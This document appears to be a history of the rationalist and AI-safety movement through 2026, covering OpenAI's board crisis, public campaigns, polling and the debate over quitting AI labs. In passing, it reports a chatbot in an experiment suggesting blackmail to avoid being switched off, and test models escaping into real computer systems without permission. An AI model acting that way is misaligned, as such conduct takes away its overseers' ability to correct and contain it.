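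The companies' defenders also ask who would have led the field instead. In 2019, Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, strongly opposed commercialising AI because he feared the incentives. Achiam (2023) nevertheless judged Altman's record on safety "way better than most alternatives", while disclosing that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success. The community's involvement may have helped if the alternative was a race among companies that had never heard of alignment, but it probably did harm if the alternative was a slower field in which Google led and felt no pressure. The evidence supports moderate forms of the first three premises but cannot settle the fourth.

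### Working inside the companies

Many people in AI safety accepted that someone would build powerful AI and decided to work at the companies building it. They expected those companies to make the most important decisions, and thought a few careful employees could influence them more than many outside critics could. Employees could also study the most advanced models, which universities could not afford to build. And if a dangerous moment came, someone with authority would already understand the problem. Open Philanthropy followed the same reasoning in 2017, when it made a grant to OpenAI that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board.

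The strategy helped the movement considerably. Legg now leads DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, and Anthropic employs one of the largest groups of safety researchers. Insiders learned how engineers train these systems and what tends to go wrong, and some took that knowledge to non-profits and governments. Through the companies, the movement could also get officials to listen. Alexander rejects the theory that warnings about AI are corporate marketing, noting that in October 2026 AI companies were themselves suggesting that the industry coordinate to slow down.

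Working for an AI company also gave people reasons to keep quiet or to view their employer's plans favourably. A researcher with shares in the company becomes richer as it grows, and can lose friends as well as income by leaving in protest. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Their decisions show that money does not keep everyone quiet, but outsiders cannot know how many others made the opposite choice.

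The strategy split the rationalists as well. Those who joined Anthropic could argue that a careful company at the front of the field would develop better safety methods and set an example for its rivals. Yudkowsky and others who wanted to stop the race saw Anthropic as another competitor. Both sides accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone, but they disagreed about whether a responsible person could help to build it.

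### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board was the clearest test of what influence inside a company could achieve. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the six directors had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner was a policy researcher who had worked for Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a technology executive who had sat on the board of an EA charity. To dismiss Altman, they needed the support of Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora, neither of whom had come from the movement.

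Many people immediately assumed that the directors had acted out of fear of AI. Two days after the dismissal, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) described Andreessen's fury at the "doomer" movement. Some people who worried about AI liked the same explanation. When his Nobel Prize was announced, Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, said he was proud that one of his students had fired Altman (Hetzner, 2024). He thought Altman cared more about profits than safety.

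The directors have mostly talked about honesty. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year. It also reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

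TMTPost's *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* concludes that the crisis was a failure of governance and had nothing to do with ideology. A law firm's review for OpenAI's new board also found that the old directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, called Altman's dismissal "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had concealed.

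The evidence for a dispute about honesty is stronger, because several witnesses described the same behaviour and Sutskever's doubts dated back to at least 2017, when he and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. But honesty and safety were hard to separate at OpenAI, because directors who were supposed to stop a dangerous project depended on the chief executive to tell them about it. Republic World reports that Sutskever said in court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. The directors could think that Altman's lack of candour made their job impossible without believing that a particular model was about to escape.

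The directors lost control almost at once. Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Many of them also stood to lose money, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares. The board discussed merging with Anthropic and putting Amodei in charge, which suggests that the directors knew whom to contact in the network, but the merger did not happen. Sutskever feared that the company would be destroyed and signed the staff's letter too. Altman returned after five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

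The movement had spent years placing careful people near the most important decisions. Two of them helped vote Altman out as OpenAI's chief executive, but they could not replace him. They had not explained their decision to the staff, many of whom trusted Altman more than they trusted the board. They also had no other source for the computing power that OpenAI rented from Microsoft, and without it a board devoted to safety would have controlled very little.

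## Public attention from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it two months later. The rationalists had spent two decades trying to persuade researchers and donors that AI could be dangerous. Journalists and politicians now wanted to know whether it was, and many of them heard the rationalists' answer for the first time.

Public attention to the warnings about AI, agreement with them, and their influence on company and government decisions rose and fell at different times after 2022. Attention came in bursts, the largest in September 2026. Agreement among Americans slipped after the first burst and later recovered. Influence on governments peaked in late 2023, shrank in early 2025 and had only partly returned by the end of 2026.

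### The campaigns of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its more capable model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. FLI led the campaign, and the rationalists supplied much of the argument, especially the fear that people could lose control of their civilisation.

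Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. A week later TIME published an article setting out his alternative. He expected that "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth" would die if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, as Transformer quotes him. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and was willing to see governments enforce it with air strikes on data centres. The next day a reporter raised the article at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed. But the article also reached John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore who says he had known nothing about AI. He now runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction from AI.

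On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. He had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of one network can pool what each has learned. Yoshua Bengio published an essay that month on how "rogue" AIs might arise. Rationalists did not lead either man to change his mind, but both now used arguments that the community had been making for years, such as that a machine might seek control as a step towards some other goal.

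Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It was easy for them to sign because it did not explain how AI would kill people or ask anyone to stop building it. The central idea came from the rationalists, although a machine-learning researcher's organisation gathered the signatures.

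Governments responded that November, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could do "catastrophic" harm. Britain also set up a public institute to test AI models. The rationalists took no part in the diplomacy, but the institute recruited from the research network they had helped to build.

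ChatGPT also changed what people wrote on LessWrong. Researchers collected 884 posts on AI risk and alignment from the year before its release and the year after. They read some closely and separated "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. They then wrote 32 typical sentences for each category and used a language program to score every post by its similarity to those sentences. The posts shifted clearly towards tangible risks after ChatGPT came out, and slightly further after GPT-4. Most writers discussed both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into camps. The researchers checked only 40 posts by hand, and a score based on wording can reflect a vivid example rather than a post's main argument. Still, the result suggests that the community was turning to more concrete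 risks while newspaper readers were being introduced to its most abstract scenarios.

Support from famous people did not start a mass movement. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure of public attention, since people who have just read a front-page story may not need to look it up. But people who planned to write to a politician or join a campaign would probably have searched for more information.

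### A veto, a summit and a bestseller

In 2024 California came close to turning some of the warnings into law. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and would have faced legal action if the models caused a catastrophe. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

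The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky. A year later the campaigners won a milder law on catastrophic risk, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but does not make them liable for catastrophes.

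Safety advocates lost more ground abroad. In February 2025 France hosted a successor to the Bletchley meeting and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, and days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The leaders of the new American government feared regulation and Chinese competition more than superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio had not withdrawn their warnings, so the change was mainly political.

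The rationalists led the next campaign themselves. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that engineers train modern AI without designing its aims line by line, and so cannot choose the aims it develops. They also repeated MIRI's older argument that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill people in pursuit of those aims. They called for an international treaty to halt work on superintelligence and monitor the specialised chips it needs.

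*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller, but reviewers were divided. New Scientist's reviewer rejected its argument, while the Guardian's found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, complained that the case still depended on a sudden leap in AI's abilities and that Yudkowsky and Soares had done too little to defend this assumption. Hanson had made a similar objection in 2008.

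### Sanders, paid videos and small protests

In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, had built his career on opposing the power of billionaires. Transformer argues that this made him a natural ally, because stopping superintelligence would mean restraining some very rich companies. Sanders also had an audience that few rationalists could have reached alone, and he appeared in a widely watched video with Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who founded the research group Palisade.

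Other groups paid online creators to reach a larger audience. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. FLI funded 30 projects of this kind. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported creators for eight weeks, provided that 60 per cent of their work in that time was about AI's effects on society. Its fellows included former climate campaigners and someone who had made videos about romance novels.

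Such videos can attract attention without convincing people. Hank Green, whose show ran the sponsored episode, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Exaggeration can also attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being switched off. Few people watched it until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

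Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that extinction is a good subject for a public campaign. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggest this is because people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and better remember things they can connect to their own lives. The test is useful evidence about persuasion, but it does not establish which danger is greatest. Two of the paper's writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI and has an interest in showing that campaigns need expert help.

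In March 2026 campaigners rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The speakers included Soares and Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the protest group PauseAI. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One of the movement's demands was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else did.

On 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Outside the movement, some people cheered the attack on social media, which alarmed AI safety researchers. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him,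 when old clips surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories a proper reaction to the AI race. He said he regretted the remarks. Campaigners who tell the public that a few companies may kill everyone have to explain why violence is still wrong and would not help. The movement had not needed to do this when it spoke mainly to researchers.

The industry was also spending on politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, reported raising more than $75 million to support candidates friendly to AI, and claimed $140 million. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI.

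### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. His colleagues could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

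MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives the figure as views over several days. Views are the safer description, since one person can see a post many times. Even so, the post got far more views than any of the paid videos, without paid promotion.

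Events that summer had prepared the audience. MPR News recounts that first one of the two companies and then the other disclosed that models under test had escaped and got into real computer systems without permission. In 2023 readers had to imagine an AI escaping its makers' control, but by September 2026 they had read about two smaller cases.

Coxon's colleagues then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had earlier worked at MIRI, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, thought extinction could come in the next few years. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, but it is strong evidence that such views were not limited to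 outsiders, since he knew the systems well and stayed in his job. Others attacked Coxon's background instead of his argument.

In Washington, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, also names Republicans. Their proposals differed greatly:

- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
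- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill, written with a Republican, to require a "kill switch" that a person could operate.
- Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress.

The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency. The House had four days of business left before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee, partly because it would mean the lawmaker's own staff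 didn't have to learn about AI.

The News International credits the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill, which had not happened in a decade of hearings. The post's influence was real, but much smaller than the attention might suggest. A reporter's question about extinction had drawn laughter at the White House in March 2023. In September 2026 members of Congress took the same question seriously, but their leaders did not schedule a vote.

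### What the polls measured

The longest useful series on public belief comes from the polling company YouGov. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and put the same question to a smaller sample that November. In the figures below, the late 2024 result comes from a summary of YouGov's results by MarketingProfs, a marketing website, and the last result comes from YouGov (2025).

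| Date | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern was therefore no higher in the summer of 2025 than in the spring of 2023, despite two more years of warnings and ChatGPT. The difference between 46 and 43 per cent is within the June poll's margin of error of about 4 points, but the fall to 36 per cent is too large to attribute so readily to sampling error. That fall came when politicians were also losing interest. Neither the letters nor the summits had produced a lasting rise in concern. In the late-2024 poll, concern reached 49 per cent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, so ignorance alone cannot explain the concern.

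People can also be concerned about a possibility without expecting it to happen. An earlier YouGov article reported that at least four other possible causes of extinction each worried more Americans than AI did in April 2023. After six years of polling on the question in Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) recorded a sudden rise in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. This rise shows that the publicity of 2023 persuaded some people, at least for a time.

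By September 2026 the fear that AI would end humanity was becoming a mark of political identity in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the latest answers with those of 2023, when liberals and conservatives were almost equally concerned. Concern had since risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, moving from 45 to 44 per cent. Unless concern had fallen sharply among moderates, the overall figure had passed its 2023 level. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from later that month with a similar division, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

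Americans agreed more about the speed of AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent of adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and only 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. The figures come from a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. The AP-NORC figures are probably more reliable than YouGov's, because NORC recruits its panel by random selection, while YouGov weights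 answers from volunteers.

The polls do not show that 64 per cent of Americans accept the rationalists' warning, because someone may want AI to slow down over jobs, electricity bills or fake videos. In an earlier YouGov poll (2026), conducted in the spring, 75 per cent of 1,099 adults wanted more regulation of AI and 64 per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs. These views were widespread five months before most people had heard of Coxon. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a position closer to Bengio's in 2023 than to Yudkowsky's.

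Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's earlier figure of 43 per cent came from a different question, so the gap does not measure a change over time. Quinnipiac also found that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. People who fear voice-cloning fraud and rationalists who fear superintelligence could both support the independent safety standards that 86 per cent wanted.

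### Whether to quit the laboratories

Coxon's resignation also reopened the community's old argument about working at AI companies, and more members urged their employees to leave. Scott Alexander objected in a LessWrong post, "Against SURA", and some of the movement's best-known figures joined the debate that followed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA as "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, its supporters believe that companies which take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals continue. They also believe that employees who take it seriously should resign, even from safety jobs, and that a country should restrict AI even if China does not.

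Alexander compared two broad plans. He preferred Plan A, a worldwide pause, but thought it would probably fail. Plan C covers what people should do if there is no worldwide pause. Under Plan C, he wanted the companies most concerned about alignment to have a lead over the others, pause together near the point of danger, and use the time to make their systems safe. Resignations might make a worldwide pause more likely by alarming the public, but they would also leave the most dangerous work to people who cared less about safety.

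The trade-off can be written as a sum. If *p* is the chance of getting a pause, *a* the chance of survival with one, and *c* the chance of survival without one, then:

chance of survival = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10 per cent, *a* is 90 per cent and *c* is 40 per cent. The total is then 45 per cent. If a wave of resignations raised *p* to 15 per cent but cut *c* to 35 per cent, the total would fall to about 43 per cent, and Alexander would be right to oppose it. If it cut *c* only to 38 per cent, the total would rise to about 46 per cent. If *c* were only 4 per cent to begin with, the total would start at 12.6 per cent, and the same rise in *p* would bring it to at least 13.5 per cent, even if the resignations cut *c* to zero. People who think that nobody can align a superintelligence during a race therefore have good reason to favour quitting, while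 people more hopeful about alignment may not.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted that a pause might well fail and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he denied that quitting had the downsides Alexander claimed. He thought reasonable versions of SURA would probably help even without a pause, and that people who resigned while raising the alarm had obviously had an effect. He also thought it was wrong in itself to help build something that might kill everyone, and that anyone doing so needed a very good reason. Coxon's resignation supports his point that quitting can raise awareness, but it is only one case. Later resignations may get much less notice, and each would still remove a worried employee.

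Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) describes a company that stops research on new capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its researchers and income. Alexander's supporters might prefer that each company promise to stop only if the others do. Irving replied that such promises are harder than they look, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour. His proposal answers much of Alexander's worry about surrendering the lead, provided the company really would resume and its rivals did not simply wait for it to do so.

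In late November Vitalik Buterin, one of MIRI's largest donors, joined the dispute. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) wrote that he had admired Alexander since he was a teenager but saw little practical difference between Plan C and a plain nationalist race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side can. He cited Alexander's own essay urging people to prefer "asymmetric weapons" such as logical debate, which work better for those who are right, and objected that a race for technical superiority works equally well for anyone with enough chips.

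*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he had ranked a mutual pause that included governments first, and a pause among the most careful companies second. The dispute was narrower than its tone suggested. Alexander, Mowshowitz and Buterin all thought the race dangerous, and Mowshowitz considered the practical differences smaller than they first appeared. They disagreed about what a conscientious person should do while the race continued, a question that matters most to the few thousand people who could resign.

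### Whether the community is still the hub

Rationalists and effective altruists were still at the centre of research on catastrophic AI risk in 2026. The dispute over resignations took place largely on LessWrong and its members' blogs, and an executive at Anthropic, a British government scientist and a cryptocurrency billionaire all had reasons to care what people wrote there. Public campaigning, however, had become much less centralised.

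PauseAI and ControlAI, the best-known of the newer groups, took the rationalist community's central argument and some of its staff and supporters, and added street protests, advertising and lobbying. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. The rationalists' own institutions had mostly avoided such work, but MIRI has since begun to copy it. In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign with plans for cinema advertisements and posters in New York. On LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the campaign's film did not define superintelligence or explain why it would kill anyone, so it would mainly persuade viewers that extinction was bad. Another member replied that plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and knew the idea. The exchange suggests that the community was still learning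 how to address people outside it.

Unions and churches are further removed from the rationalist community. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a shared declaration on AI, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge", that labour unions and a conservative think tank signed. The right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck endorsed it, as did Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, in May 2026, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Unions have members whose jobs are at stake, and the Catholic Church has its own long tradition of thought about human dignity and work, so both have reasons to care about AI that don't depend on LessWrong. Neither is likely to give up its other concerns for the sake of preventing extinction.

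In November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer group that Nader founded in 1971, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to a Claims Journal report that month, the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Several of those leaders had first met the argument through the rationalists, and the plaintiffs had in turn learned it from the companies.

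The newcomers bring the large numbers of supporters that the rationalists lack, but they may also change the cause's aims. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that rich technologists' talk of extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance and children would. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, feared that a popular movement would drop existential risk in favour of whatever drew a crowd, and would waste the credibility of the field's experts. McCoy replied that Congress would deal with AI anyway and would listen to whoever turned up. The polls offer some support for both views. Far more Americans want AI to slow down than rank extinction among their main worries about it. A coalition could therefore probably win new rules, but those rules might concern data centres and chatbots for children more than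 superintelligence.

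## The charge that the source discredits the warning

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 led many commentators to look closely at the rationalists for the first time, and some disliked what they found. Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political site Talking Points Memo, had read that Coxon spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles. In the site's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Marshall called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism "a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas". (Longtermists believe that how people's actions affect the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics.) He was worried that so many people predicting doom came from that world. But he admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge AI himself, and he refused to conclude that AI was fine just because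 the ideas were absurd.

Other critics have drawn that conclusion, or come close to it. Their argument has three steps:

1. The people giving the warning belong to a group with a certain trait, such as a strange ideology, a history of abuse or a financial interest.
2. Groups with that trait tend to hold unreliable beliefs.
3. People should therefore discount the warning.

### When it matters who is speaking

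In philosophy, rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. The term applies when people can check the claim for themselves. For example, anyone can examine the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable system could pursue almost any aim. If the thesis is false, critics would need to look for the mistake in its reasoning rather than in Yudkowsky's character.

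But much of the warning reaches the public as personal judgement. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, outsiders could not reconstruct his estimate. They had to decide how far to trust him, and his record, interests and friends were all relevant to that decision. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, makes this fairer version of the charge. He accuses the community of fostering abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and thinks this history matters because the community's former members now want the public to trust them about AI.

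Probability theory gives a way to work out how much such a discount can achieve:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose someone initially gives catastrophe a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If a group is three times as likely to warn of danger when it is real as when it is not, its warning raises those odds to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. If the group would warn people either way, the estimate stays at 5 per cent. The warning would lower the estimate only if the group were more likely to give it when there was no danger, which is hard to believe even of very unreliable people. Discrediting the rationalists can therefore remove their warning as evidence of danger, but it provides almost no evidence that AI is safe.

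### TESCREAL and the history of eugenics

The most ambitious attack on the community's ideas comes from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google over a paper on the harms of language models and later founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

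In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper. Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, from a second that emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within one generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres trace the other six movements in the bundle back to it. They also find that the movements share members, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief that AI will bring either paradise or apocalypse.

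DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* is mainly an attack on building AGI. In it, Gebru and Torres present the eugenic tradition as a source of the wish to build AGI, and accuse the builders of using the language of safety to avoid accountability. They argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with defined purposes instead.

Some of this history is accurate. The rationalists grew out of the Extropians mailing list, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. That ancestry could even make the community less reliable, since people who value intelligence above other qualities may exaggerate what a very intelligent machine could do. Ernest Davis raised that doubt about Bostrom in 2015 without mentioning eugenics.

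But descent from eugenicists proves little by itself. According to an article from the University of Fribourg, Julian Huxley, a biologist who helped to popularise transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He was also the first head of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund. If his involvement discredits AI safety, it discredits wildlife conservation too. Gebru and Torres need evidence of present attitudes, and they offer some, including offensive statements by prominent figures and support for the work of Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ. This is a serious charge against the people concerned, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could escape human control.

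The label also groups opponents together. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that the investor Marc Andreessen once called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed, while Yudkowsky wants to ban the most advanced research. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the two men share assumptions outsiders may miss, such as that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan, who belongs to the rationalist community, objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that a critic can discredit anything by grouping it with enough bad things. The seven movements are more closely connected than an arbitrary group, but because the label covers both Yudkowsky and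 Andreessen, it discredits the denial of danger as much as the warning.

The attack on TESCREAL has critics on the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote an essay that treats the attack as a conspiracy theory. They discussed the essay on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). Both favour a left-wing futurism, so they are defending some of the ideas under attack.

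According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is at least as drastic as what Yudkowsky wants. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree about which harms should count most.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, build on Gebru and Torres to argue that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. They used a language model to help classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of this gap follows from their definitions. They assigned each paper to a single class and listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper mainly about racist software could not count as a safety paper. Their finding that company safety plans rarely contain any threshold for racial harm does not depend on these definitions,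 so it is a better reason to think the field's priorities are too narrow.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) also finds ideology in Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and a future in which people survive comfortably but never reach advanced technology. Someone who does not share Bostrom's hopes for space settlement and enhanced humans can reject the second part of the definition and still have reason to fear extinction.

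Gebru and Torres also compare the movements to a religion, as critics have since at least 2009. Zack Davis, a longtime rationalist, responded to the comparison in emails to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter who was writing a book about the community. Davis asked why Yudkowsky had inspired a movement when Ray Kurzweil, whose promises of immortality sound much more religious, had not. He thought it was because programmers found Yudkowsky's reasoning credible as a literal description of the world. That helps explain why they believed him, but people can sincerely believe that a bad argument is literally true.

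### Half a dozen dysfunctional groups

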